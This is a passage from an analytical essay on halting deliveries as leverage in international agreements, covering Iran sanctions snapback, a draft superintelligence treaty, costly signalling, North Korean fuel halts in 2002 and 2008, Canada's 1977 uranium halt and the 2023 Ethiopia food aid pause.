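Iran, Russia and China say that snapback never legally happened, partly because the three European governments skipped the deal's dispute procedure. By Sedehi's account, that procedure could take up to 50 days: 15 each for a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board, and five for the commission to consider the board's opinion. The Council's 30 days would bring the total to 80, so the Europeans would have had to begin by 30 July. They had started the procedure in 2020 but had not completed it.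 They had earlier rejected Iran's justification for reducing its own commitments on the same ground, that Iran had not completed the procedure.

Iran and its supporters also argue that the Europeans acted in bad faith and could not enforce a bargain whose economic benefits they had failed to deliver. RUSI's *Snapback*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that the three European governments are fully within their rights, because Iran, Russia and China had all accepted the clause. The clause requires only a notification, which favours the Europeans, but the full dispute procedure is annexed to the same resolution. No court has decided the matter.

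The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and restrict arms deals and ballistic missile work. They could return without a Council vote, but enforcement has been much harder to restore. The Council's sanctions committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block any decision. The committee still had no chair in September 2026, and the dispute over who should lead it contributed to a deadlock across the Council's work, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). The panel of experts meant to investigate breaches needed a vote to continue, and that month Russia and China vetoed another year for it. The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved its members.

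Inspectors had not regained access either. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Iran said it would resume inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and that its ambassador called safe access to bombed sites "materially impossible". In November the IAEA still had no access to key facilities other than the Bushehr power plant and could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the 2025 strikes, and inspectors have not been able to establish what became of it.

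Snapback did not deter Iran from breaking the deal's limits, probably because the United States had already reimposed its own sanctions, which left Iran with less to lose. Nobody can tell whether Iran would have gone further without the clause. The threat does seem to have had some effect in 2025, since Iran reached its agreement with the inspectors 12 days after the Europeans gave notice. Iran abandoned that agreement once the sanctions were back.

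The automatic rule left some room to bargain, because the Council could have voted for an extension at any point in the 30 days. The expiry date was the tighter limit, because the Europeans would have lost their leverage if they had waited past it. The clause was also much easier to use than to reverse, since one government's letter could start the return of sanctions, but lifting them again requires a Council decision that any of the five permanent members can veto. A better clause might have let the Europeans pause the 30 days while inspectors checked whether Iran was keeping its promise, and restored sanctions relief by a set procedure if it was.

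### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an AI treaty with a faster procedure for resolving doubts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs and monitors large clusters of AI chips. No government has adopted the draft.

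A state that suspects a violation would follow these steps:

1. It notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If that does not settle the matter, it can ask the treaty's Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection of a suspected site.
3. If the Council agrees to an inspection by consensus, the suspected state must give access within 24 hours.
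4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. They chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they hope the deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting alone. However, the dispute article sets no deadline for the Council's decision. If the Council takes three months, cutting the clarification period to five days will have saved little time.

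The consensus requirement is a more serious weakness. The United States and China would be the Executive Council's first members, so unless the rules exclude the suspected state from the decision, either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under snapback, sanctions return if the Security Council fails to act, whereas under the draft treaty no challenge inspection takes place if the Executive Council fails to act.

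A state could still take protective actions on "credible evidence" that another was trying to develop superintelligence. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and carrying out military strikes. Except in emergencies, they are a last resort under the draft, after measures such as trade restrictions. The Council must review each action, but a review could not undo the destruction of a data centre if the evidence was wrong.

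The draft treaty also includes a reversible halt. If its technical body judges that it cannot verify what monitored chips are doing, their operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. This requires no finding of a violation, and the operator can switch the chips on again when verification improves. Negotiators could extend the same idea to disputes. If a state failed to clarify a concern within five days, the operator would have to switch off the chips at the suspected site for, say, 30 days, unless inspectors cleared the site sooner. This would give a suspicious state a response short of sabotage or force, though an honest state would lose some computing time. The rule would not work for a site whose location nobody knew.

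### What a usable halt contains

Suppose that a country has promised to admit inspectors in return for monthly fuel, and that it turns them away on 3 May. The supplier could send a notice on 5 May with these terms:

- The supplier will withhold fuel from 1 June unless inspectors complete the visit before then.
- The reason is the refused visit, which is not a finding that the country has a forbidden programme.
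- Shipments will resume within seven days of a completed visit, or of an equivalent check by inspectors whom both sides accept.
- The halt will end on 1 October unless the supplier issues a new notice with reasons.
- Fuel for hospitals and supplies for the remaining monitoring equipment will continue throughout.

The supplier is often legally required to give notice, which also gives the country nearly four weeks to correct a mistake before it loses anything. If waiting that long could make the supplier miss its response window, it should shorten the notice period and explain why. When the supplier cites a specific problem, such as a visit refused on a known date, rather than "doubts about your compliance", the country knows what it has to explain or put right.

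The condition for ending a halt can make it both shorter and more effective. In the four-month example, honest and cheating counterparties each averaged 2.5. If an honest one could clear itself within a month by admitting inspectors, its average would rise to 2.86, while a cheat that could not risk an inspection would stay at 2.5. Offering an equivalent check helps an honest country that has secrets at the site. Deliveries can also resume in stages. In November 2026 the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" towards the return of its inspectors to Iran, and a supplier could match each step with part of the withheld delivery.

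A review date should force a decision on whether to continue the halt. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the Iran sanctions committee must report to the Council every 90 days. These reports keep the subject on the agenda, but the sanctions continue whether or not anyone discusses them. If a halt instead lapses on its review date unless the supplier renews it, the supplier has to justify continuing it. A justified halt may then lapse through inattention or because the supplier's allies are tired of it. That risk is greater when a committee decides and its members can veto renewal, so automatic expiry better suits a supplier acting alone.

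The supplier should write exemptions into the original notice. Under the Iran sanctions, Russia and China can block the committee that considers requests for exemptions, so a hospital that needed its approval could wait indefinitely, even if no member objected to the supplies.

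## What a halt tells the counterparty

A counterparty may not believe even a clear and reasonable notice of suspension, because a supplier that intends to resume deliveries and one that wants to leave the arrangement can send the same letter. The counterparty therefore judges the supplier's intentions from other evidence, such as what the supplier loses by halting and how well it has kept earlier promises.

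### Costs that make a halt believable

A costly signal is an act that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by doing the same. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending something they will not get back whatever happens next, as a government does when it mobilises troops. Or they can tie their hands by setting up a loss they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, as a leader does by making a public threat when voters would punish a retreat.

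A halt can sink a cost or tie the hands of the side that halts. An exporter that stops shipments sinks a cost because it loses sales, and a developer that pauses its own AI work likewise gives up progress. A government that publicly promises to send no fuel until inspectors return ties its hands, because breaking the promise would embarrass it.

Suppose a supplier that really insists on inspections would give up to 10 to get them, while one that is only posturing would give up no more than 2. (The numbers are invented.) If a halt costs 5 in lost sales, only the first kind of supplier will halt, so the counterparty learns which kind it faces. If a halt saves the supplier 5, both kinds will halt and the counterparty learns almost nothing.

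Suspending aid usually saves money. *Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2008) puts American spending on the oil consortium KEDO at $90.5 million in 2002 and $2.3 million in 2003, the year after the shipments stopped. A government looking for an excuse to stop paying would have halted too, though the saving does not show that Washington was insincere. If such a government would halt in 95 per cent of disputes like this one and a sincere government in 60 per cent, and North Korea had initially thought the two equally likely, the halt would have raised its suspicion that Washington wanted an excuse from 50 to 61 per cent.

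In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they run a higher risk of war because backing down is harder. A supplier that has publicly committed itself to a badly chosen condition may likewise be unable to accept a sensible compromise.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two other types of cost: those a party incurs over time after sending the signal, and those it incurs at the start but can partly recover if it follows through. In his experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and recoverable costs could do so even when they were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) offers some evidence that politicians read signals as the theory assumes. In its survey experiment, both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved members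 of Israel's parliament judged a leader to be, though they might read a real adversary differently.

### Showing that deliveries will resume

The counterparty also needs to believe that deliveries will restart if it complies. A supplier can prove its resolve without convincing the counterparty of this.

Andrew Kydd (2000) modeled how states can reassure each other with costly signals. Two trustworthy states can build trust if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. One state then makes a concession large enough that a state planning to exploit the other would not make it, but small enough that an honest state would. Kydd applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, whose cuts to Soviet forces would have been a poor choice for someone planning to attack Western Europe. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments,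 and the results largely supported it.

A halt reduces the supplier's exposure to the counterparty, whereas Kydd recommends increasing it. An untrustworthy supplier would be at least as willing to halt as a trustworthy one, so the supplier has to offer reassurance separately, for example by paying a deposit that it forfeits if the counterparty meets the condition and deliveries do not restart on time.

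The less likely the supplier thinks the counterparty is to meet the condition, the larger the deposit must be to deter a false promise. Suppose a supplier secretly wants to leave, and would gain 4 by promising to resume and then breaking the promise. If it thinks there is an even chance that the counterparty will readmit inspectors, a deposit of 10 gives it an expected loss of 5, which is enough to deter it. If it thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 1, and the deposit would have to be more than 40.

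A supplier risks little by falsely promising to resume deliveries if the counterparty will almost certainly never meet the condition. Demanding a confession, or the surrender of equipment that the counterparty may not have, is therefore little evidence that the supplier wants to resume.

### North Korea, 2002

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea was to freeze its plutonium programme in return for oil and reactors from KEDO. On 14 November 2002, KEDO's board suspended the oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. A KEDO official told Kerr that the shipment already on its way arrived on 18 November.

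KEDO made future shipments depend on North Korea dismantling its uranium enrichment. It also demanded that North Korea promptly eliminate its whole nuclear weapons programme, said that the country's future relations with the board's members depended on this, and announced a review of KEDO's other work there.

The board called the programme "a clear and serious violation", although outsiders could not yet verify it. James Kelly, the American envoy, said he had told North Korean officials that the United States had information about the programme, but had not confronted them with the evidence. He was certain that they had then admitted to it. North Korean officials told Don Oberdorfer, a journalist who visited soon afterwards, that they had claimed only to be "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, so the suspicion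 had substance, but the plant does not show how far the work had got by 2002.

A week after the halt, a spokesman in the North Korean Foreign Ministry's *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002) called the decision a "wanton violation" of the only article of the Agreed Framework that anyone had observed. He accused the United States of making the decision itself and forcing it on KEDO. He said that North Korea had proposed a non-aggression treaty on 25 October and that the oil halt was the American answer.

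The freeze ended within weeks, as Kerr, in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, describes:

- On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the frozen facilities, and asked it to remove its seals and cameras.
- Between 22 and 24 December North Korea cut the seals itself and disrupted the surveillance equipment.
- On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December.
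- On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It claimed that this took effect at once, although the treaty requires three months' notice.

A shortage of oil can hardly explain North Korea's decision of 12 December. The last cargo had arrived only 24 days earlier, and the December shipment was the first that KEDO withheld. North Korea said it needed the reactor for electricity, and it may have been planning for the winter. But the announced halt had barely begun to affect its fuel supply, so its interpretation of the halt probably mattered more than the missing fuel.

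### Four ways to read the oil halt

Washington wanted the halt to show North Korea that the United States and its allies would not pay for a freeze on one route to the bomb while North Korea followed another. The board's unanimity supported reading the halt as a sign of resolve, since South Korea and Japan had a great deal to lose from a crisis.

North Korea could also see the halt as an American pretext for leaving the agreement. President George W. Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and his administration had published a strategy that emphasised pre-emptive attacks on countries developing weapons of mass destruction. American officials' statements after the halt fitted this reading. On 3 January 2003 the State Department's spokesman said that North Korea must dismantle its programmes before any negotiation. Three days later a White House official would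 not tell Kerr what the United States would do if it complied. On 8 January the White House press secretary ruled out discussing renewed oil shipments. In November KEDO had named something North Korea could do to get the oil back, but eight weeks later the American government would not confirm that the offer stood. According to Manyin and Nikitin, the Bush administration later sought to end KEDO.

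Someone who already distrusted Washington might even have concluded that it had never meant to keep the bargain. KEDO had planned to finish the first reactor by 2003, but by late 2002 nobody expected it before 2008. The full amount of oil had also rarely arrived on time. These delays may have had other causes, but a supplier with a poor record of delivery finds it harder to present a halt as a defence of the agreement.

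A fourth explanation is domestic politics. From 1998, Congress would not release money for KEDO unless the president certified progress in nuclear and missile talks with North Korea. After the reported admission, the administration would have had trouble asking Congress to pay for more oil, whatever its own preference. If domestic pressure causes a halt, the counterparty's concessions may not end it, because they may not satisfy the legislators who demanded it.

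These explanations may all be partly true, and officials in one government may support a halt for different reasons. A counterparty may still assume the most hostile one. In a survey experiment, Kim (2022) found in *Quick on the Draw* that Americans treated the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but were sceptical when a state withdrew a large part of its army. If North Korean officials had a similar bias, they would have taken the halt as evidence of hostility more readily than they would have believed any promise to end it. But Kim studied the American public, and officials in Pyongyang may reason differently.

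### The argument over the 2002 halt

Peter Hayes, who directed the Nautilus Institute, which studies security in north-east Asia, criticised the halt in *Tactically Smart, Strategically Stupid* (2002), the day after KEDO announced it. He argued that heavy fuel oil was worth little to North Korea, so withholding it gave the United States too little leverage for such a large demand. The halt also put the rest of the bargain at risk, he wrote, and left almost no time to settle the uranium dispute, when there might otherwise have been a few months.

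He also thought the condition was muddled. KEDO tied the oil only to dismantling enrichment, but its wider demand for prompt elimination conflicted with the Agreed Framework's schedule for resolving older questions about plutonium. The New York Times misreported the wider demand as the condition for resuming shipments, and North Korean officials could have made the same mistake.

Hayes predicted that North Korea would respond in kind, and listed restarting the reactor and taking plutonium from the used fuel among its likely moves. At first, he would have asked North Korea only to freeze its enrichment work, keep the plutonium freeze, and begin dismantling and verification with South Korea or other outsiders.

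Supporters of the halt had a serious case. KEDO's board regarded the enrichment programme as a breach of four separate commitments, including the NPT. Continued oil shipments would have compensated North Korea for a freeze it was already working around. In January 2003 the United States, South Korea and Japan jointly declared that Washington would give no "quid pro quos" for obligations North Korea already had. Compensating a government twice for the same promise gives others a reason to break theirs. France's foreign ministry praised the decision as a sign of cohesive international action. The halt was also limited, because KEDO let the last cargo through, postponed a decision on the reactors, and endorsed North Korea's continued talks with South Korea, Japan and the European Union.

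Other governments doubted that pressure would work. Russia urged KEDO's members to "continue to fulfill" their commitments in full, and South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, opposed economic sanctions even though his government had voted for the halt.

Hayes was right about what North Korea would do next, but that does not prove that it would have kept the freeze if the oil had continued. North Korea also blamed American threats and the delayed reactors, and it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT once before, in 1993. Hayes's claim that the oil was nearly worthless also weakens the argument that losing it drove North Korea to restart its own reactor, unless the broken commitment mattered more than the oil.

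The most persuasive objection to the halt is that it put the IAEA inspections at risk. Inspectors were watching a reactor that could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, and spent fuel that the CIA thought held enough for several more. The expected harm from losing the inspectors was therefore high, so a halt needed a stronger justification. KEDO's members may have been nearly certain about the enrichment, but withholding a few cargoes of oil was a weak means of stopping it.

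### North Korea, 2008

By 2008 North Korea was again receiving fuel in return for limits on the same nuclear complex, at Yongbyon. It had tested a nuclear device in 2006. The next year, in six-party talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, it agreed to declare its nuclear activities and to disable the complex so that it could not be restarted for at least a year. In return it would receive political benefits and a million tons of heavy fuel oil or its equivalent, with each of the other five countries supplying an equal share.

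Both sides complained about the pace. In June 2008 North Korea said that it had completed 80 per cent of the disablement steps but received only 36 per cent of the energy aid. It also handed over its declaration that month and expected to be removed from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Washington refused to remove it until the two sides agreed on how to verify the declaration. North Korea stopped disabling the complex on 14 August, according to *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* (Crail 2008). In September it removed seals and cameras and barred the inspectors from the plant.

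Christopher Hill, the American negotiator, went to Pyongyang at the start of October. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* recounts that the United States took North Korea off the list on 11 October and that North Korea readmitted the inspectors two days later. American officials said North Korea had also agreed orally to let inspectors take samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. It replied that it was bound only by what it had put in writing. On 12 November, North Korea said it was slowing the disablement again because energy aid was late.

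Talks in Beijing that December failed over the sampling. On 12 December Sean McCormack, the State Department's spokesman, announced that fuel shipments would not go forward "absent a verification regime". The Irish Times' *US warns North Korea on nuclear activities* reported his claim that all five countries had agreed to this. Russia's envoy, Alexei Borodavkin, said the announcement had surprised Russia. The Wilson Center's *Monthly Recap* quotes him denying that Moscow had agreed to "any joint arrangements" with the United States to delay or suspend the fuel. Four days later China said the parties had confirmed they would continue deliveries.

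The United States had no fuel of its own left to withhold. It had sent 200,000 tons in five shipments, the last of them in November. Of the million tons promised, North Korea had received 597,000. The rest stood as follows:

| Donor | Still to deliver, in tons of fuel oil or equivalent | Position in December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Had completed its share |
| Russia | 50,000 | Would deliver within a few months |
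| China | 99,000 | Would deliver by the end of January |
| South Korea | About 54,000 | Was reviewing its next delivery |
| Japan | 200,000 | Had refused all along, over North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens |

The South Korean figure is the total minus the other figures. Australia and New Zealand had also offered aid worth roughly 60,000 tons to replace part of Japan's share, and now made that aid conditional on progress in verification. Even if South Korea had joined them, the halt would have affected little more than a tenth of the million tons.

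The announcement was therefore a weak signal of resolve. The United States gave up nothing by making it, and the suppliers that could have carried it out had not agreed. It also came 39 days before Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush as president, so North Korea had good reason to wait. Domestic and alliance politics may partly explain the announcement. *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*, in Arms Control Today, cites diplomats who said that Washington had coordinated closely with Japan and South Korea before the December talks, after what they saw as a failure to consult them in October. A hard line would have reassured both allies, whatever its effect on North Korea.

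The condition was easy to state but not clearly part of the bargain. The 2007 agreements linked the fuel to disablement and the declaration, and did not require a verification protocol at that stage. All six parties had just agreed in Beijing to carry out the disablement and the aid in parallel. McCormack himself was inconsistent. Ha's *US, Russia Strike Different Note on NK Fuel Aid* quotes a transcript in which he first required a verification regime and then only "progress". American negotiators could fairly reply that a declaration nobody can check is worth little, and that North Korea had gone back on an oral promise. North Korea could equally say that the United States was adding a new demand after receiving most of what it had been promised in exchange for the fuel.

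North Korea threatened to "adjust the speed of disablement" if the aid stopped. It did not halt the work immediately, and a North Korean source told a Japanese newspaper that this was because Russian and Chinese aid was still arriving. The split among the suppliers made the American threat less effective but may also have prevented a repeat of December 2002.

North Korea never signed the protocol. It launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April. The next day North Korea announced it was leaving the talks, and it expelled the inspectors again. On 25 May it carried out its second nuclear test. The fuel dispute had worsened relations, but North Korea blamed the condemnation, and the test came more than five months after the announcement of the halt. The halt failed to produce a verification agreement, but whether it made the test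 more likely is unknown.

### Canada, 1977

Canada had much better results when it stopped exporting uranium to the European Community, Japan and Switzerland. India had used Canadian-supplied material in a nuclear explosion in 1974. That December, Canada began to demand stricter safeguards (the inspections and accounting that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use). It wanted buyers to ask its permission before reprocessing Canadian uranium to extract plutonium or highly enriching it. After two years of talks, Japan and the Community still refused.

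Canada stopped the shipments around the end of 1976. The Press' *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (1977), a Reuters report in a New Zealand newspaper, says deliveries to Europe ended in December, while other accounts give January. On 22 December, Don Jamieson, the foreign minister, announced stricter rules for future contracts. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to ratify the NPT or accept international safeguards on their entire nuclear programme. In the statement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977), he accepted "the commercial consequences" of being ahead of other suppliers and regretted that they had not agreed to do the same.

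The halt quickly put pressure on Europe. By February West Germany was in difficulty because it had to receive the uranium by a deadline to send it to the Soviet Union for enrichment. The European Commission issued *European Community appeals to Canada to maintain supplies of nuclear fuel* (1977) on 3 February and *EC urges Canada to rethink uranium ban* (1977) on 14 June.

France was the main obstacle. As a nuclear power outside the NPT, it rejected the safeguards that Canada wanted. Uranium that entered one Community country could move freely to any other, so Canada needed an agreement that covered all nine members. Under a compromise that negotiators were already discussing in February, France would declare that it did not need Canadian uranium and would not import any without an agreement on safeguards.

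Another difficulty was that the American and Canadian governments both claimed the right to set conditions on uranium sent to the United States for enrichment before it reached the buyer. Japan complained that it was sometimes impossible to satisfy both. In November, Canada and the United States signed an interim agreement that did not fully solve the problem but, according to The Press' *Canadian uranium exports to resume* (1977), cleared the way for shipments to Japan and Europe.

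The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Canada's Uranium Abroad* dates the resumption of European shipments to July 1977. That is probably too early, since the European Commission's *EC's Energy Commissioner Brunner in Ottawa, talks on resumption of uranium deliveries* (1977) is dated 22 November. Canada and the Community signed their agreement on 16 January 1978, so the European halt lasted about a year. The coalition also says Japan accepted Canada's terms within months, but Japanese shipments were apparently still on hold in November.

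The Official Journal of the European Communities' *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978) shows what each side conceded. The Community promised not to use Canadian material in any nuclear explosive and accepted verification by its own inspectors and the IAEA. It would notify and consult Canada before reprocessing or highly enriching uranium it had received since 20 December 1974. These duties would last as long as the material existed. Canada would limit exports roughly to the Community's current needs, which would prevent buyers from stockpiling enough to outlast another halt.

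In return, Canada gave up most of the control it had wanted over reprocessing. The agreement recognised in principle that the two sides must agree conditions in writing, but it allowed reprocessing to go ahead in existing and planned European plants. Canada could comment on this but not forbid it. Britain had up to 18 months from December 1976 before IAEA verification of Canadian material there had to begin. Canadian uranium could pass through France for enrichment or reprocessing as long as it left afterwards.

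The coalition, which opposes uranium exports, reports that many saw a further agreement in 1980 as "a simple act of capitulation", because Canada then waived case-by-case consultation. It concludes that Canada never intended to stop selling uranium and adjusted its standards to keep its customers. This is a fair criticism of the result, but the same wish to sell made Canada's offer to resume believable. European governments could see that each month of the halt cost Canada revenue and that it would welcome an excuse to end it, which also weakened its threat to hold out for everything it had asked for.

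### Why Canada's halt worked better

The three halts differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| | KEDO, 2002 | United States, 2008 | Canada, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependence on the supplier** | Low, according to Hayes | None on American fuel, which had all arrived | High in West Germany, which faced a deadline |
| **Unity among suppliers** | The whole board agreed | Russia and China kept delivering | Other suppliers had not adopted Canada's policy |
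| **Clarity of the condition** | Dismantling enrichment, mixed with wider demands | A protocol that the 2007 agreements had not required | Written safeguards that the sides could negotiate |
| **Way back** | Unclear by January 2003 | Sign the protocol, including sampling | Sign an agreement, and shipments resume |
| **Result** | The freeze ended and inspectors left | No protocol | New safeguards, but no veto on reprocessing |

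Unity alone does not explain the results. KEDO's members were the most united and had the worst outcome, while Canada began alone and got much of what it wanted. Unity matters most when the counterparty could otherwise buy elsewhere. Canada's customers could not rely on finding a supplier with looser rules, because the United States was tightening its rules too. NZPA-Reuter's *Confidence on supply of uranium* reported that by April 1978 the United States was threatening its own uranium embargo on the Community unless the Europeans agreed to talks about safeguards.

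Canada's condition was also easier to meet. West Germany could accept more inspections without confessing to anything, since nobody had accused it of building a bomb. In 2002, North Korea would have had to admit to a secret programme and then dismantle it, at a time when it said it feared an American attack.

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. Canada had the advantage on all three of dependence, clarity and the route to resuming supply, so any of them could explain its success. It was also dealing with friendly governments that wanted electricity, and might have succeeded even with a much clumsier halt. It is therefore unknown what would have happened if KEDO had used Canada's methods in 2002.

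North Korea's own halt in the summer of 2008 is some evidence that friendly relations are not essential. It stopped disabling Yongbyon, named a specific condition, its removal from the US terrorism list, and restored access two days after the United States met it. The United States valued the disablement and had no other way to obtain it. Washington could also meet the condition without giving up much of its leverage because, as Crail points out, many restrictions on North Korea would remain in force on other grounds.

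## Who bears the cost of a halt

Canada and its uranium customers could end their own losses by agreeing on safeguards, but a family that loses its food ration because officials robbed a warehouse has no way to end its loss.

Five groups may pay for a halt:

| Payer | What it may lose | Influence over compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The halting party | Sales, or the safety it was buying | Indirect, through the terms it offers |
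| The counterparty's leaders | Revenue, political support, goods they were taking | They usually decide whether to comply |
| The counterparty's population | Food, medicine, jobs | Often very little |
| Co-suppliers | Money already spent on a joint project | Some, if either side listens to them |
| Third parties who relied on the arrangement | Trade, supplies, security | Usually none |

South Korea, a co-supplier of KEDO's reactors, lost money when work on them stopped because it had financed most of the construction. Halts can also harm third parties. The United Nations sanctions imposed on Iraq in 1990 hurt Jordan because Iraq was its main export market and supplied most of its oil.

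A halt tends to hurt the population most because the leaders divide up whatever is left. Suppose a country receives 100 units of food aid, of which officials and soldiers take 20 and households get 80. A halt then cuts the supply to 40. If officials and soldiers still take their 20 first, households get only 20.

The pressure on the leaders is their own loss plus the households' loss multiplied by the weight the leaders give it. If the households lose 60, the leaders lose nothing themselves, and the weight is a tenth, the pressure is 0.1 × 60, or 6. Leaders who would lose 15 by complying will hold out, and the households will go hungry without bringing about compliance. If the leaders face an election and the weight is a half, the pressure is 30 and they will comply. More of the loss falls on the people responsible when the halt stops something the leaders use themselves, such as weapons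 parts or their own bank accounts.

A supplier that ignores the losses a halt causes others will halt too readily. With the earlier losses of 20 for a mistaken halt and 80 for missed cheating, the threshold for halting was a 20 per cent chance of cheating. If only 5 of the 20 falls on the supplier and it ignores the rest, the threshold drops to 5/85, or about 6 per cent.

### Ethiopia, 2023

In March 2023 the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) found large-scale theft of food aid in Ethiopia. WFP bought the food and brought it into the country, but in most regions the Ethiopian government estimated the need, chose the recipients and handed out the rations. This arrangement was cheap, but according to an independent evaluation published by WFP (2024), it left WFP unable to check who received the food. A 2020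 internal audit had identified the government's control of the process as a problem, and a follow-up audit found no significant progress.

According to a memo by a group of donors, reported in CTV News' *US says it has suspended all food aid to Ethiopia*, federal and regional government bodies appeared to run the scheme and army units were benefiting. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) concluded that gaps in the agency's own monitoring and incident reporting had hindered it from detecting the thefts.

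Investigators had therefore proved that theft was happening, but nobody knew how much food was missing or which recipients were still getting their share. The evaluators could not establish the scale a year later. The halt went through these stages, according to the timeline in a management update from WFP (2024):

- On 4 May WFP and USAID paused relief food in Tigray, a northern region recovering from a two-year war.
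- On 8 June they extended the pause to the whole country.
- On 31 July WFP began a test distribution in Tigray, which assisted more than 850,000 people.
- On 6 October it resumed food for refugees in 30 camps.
- On 9 December it resumed relief distributions in four regions.

People in Tigray outside the test distribution went without this relief for at least seven months. WFP had been helping to feed 6 million Ethiopians before the halt, according to VOA, and more than 20 million needed food aid. Deliveries resumed slowly, and in December WFP's three main food programmes together reached about 1.2 million people.

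Before ending the halt, the United States and the UN wanted the Ethiopian government to give up control of food distribution. WFP replaced officials with non-governmental organisations, chose households using published criteria for need and began to register them digitally. USAID resumed food aid in December on a one-year trial, during which it would keep checking whether the reforms worked, according to The EastAfrican's *USAid to resume food aid across Ethiopia next month* (2023).

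WFP staff and partner organisations told the evaluators that targeting had greatly improved, although the new system costs more to run. Diversion remained a concern. The first observation in the WFP Office of the Inspector General's *Internal Audit of WFP Operations in Ethiopia* (2025) covers aid diversion and food sales.

### Counting the deaths in Tigray

Local health authorities and Mekelle University studied hunger deaths in Tigray while the halt was in force. Health workers went from house to house between 15 and 29 August 2023 in 9 of the region's 88 subdistricts and 53 of its 643 camps for displaced people. The Associated Press article *Researchers have verified 1,329 hunger deaths in Ethiopia’s Tigray region* (2023) reports that hunger accounted for more than 68 per cent of the deaths investigated, and that monthly deaths from all causes in the areas studied rose from 159 in March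 to 305 in July.

The count of 1,329 deaths starts at the ceasefire of November 2022, about six months before WFP's date for the Tigray pause, so it is not the number of people killed by the halt. The rise in deaths from March to July is better evidence of the halt's effect, but it has no comparison group. Food is usually scarcer in the months before the harvest, and families may remember a death in July more reliably than one in March. The halt's starting date is also uncertain, since VOA puts the halt in Tigray in March.

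Hunger in Tigray was getting worse before WFP's pause began. The number of children admitted to hospital for malnutrition there rose by 196 per cent between April 2022 and April 2023, according to a UN update cited in Coast Reporter's *Hunger kills hundreds after US and UN pause food aid*. The total for the whole region was almost certainly higher than 1,329, but extrapolating from the areas studied would be reliable only if those areas were typical.

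The evidence that the halt did serious harm is still strong. About 5.4 million of Tigray's 6 million people relied on aid. The independent evaluation, in WFP's *Summary report on the evaluation of the country strategic plan for Ethiopia* (2025), found a "notable negative impact" on food security nationwide, and found that a five-month suspension of relief and school meals had raised the risk of malnutrition and led more children to drop out of school. But WFP's director, Cindy McCain, had said in June that school meals and nutrition programmes would "continue uninterrupted", according to UN News' *UN suspends food assistance as Ethiopia wrestles with aid diversions*.

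### Whether WFP should have kept delivering

When WFP stopped deliveries, McCain argued in its statement that aid workers must be able to reach the most vulnerable people "unimpeded and without diversion". Food that soldiers take does not feed the hungry, and donors may stop funding aid if they see it on sale in markets. The halt also removed most of the government's role in choosing recipients within months, which the audits had not done.

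Eight days after the Tigray pause began, Teklehaymanot Weldemichel urged the agencies to reconsider because Tigray was already short of food and its peace was fragile (*USAID, WFP aid suspension in Tigray will hinder peace process*, 2023). A bishop in Tigray later called the halt "a disaster" in CNBC Africa's *SPECIAL REPORT-UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted*. A surgeon quoted in Inkstick's *Stopping Food Aid Is Punishing Ethiopia's Most Vulnerable People* called it "a death sentence".

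Some of this disagreement is about time. Suppose that thieves take half the food, that a seven-month halt stops all of it, and that the reforms then raise the share reaching households to 90 per cent. Households lose the equivalent of 3.5 months of full deliveries during the halt. Once deliveries resume, they gain an extra 0.4 of a month's full delivery each month, so they recover the lost tonnage in almost nine months, but this doesn't help anyone who starved during the halt.

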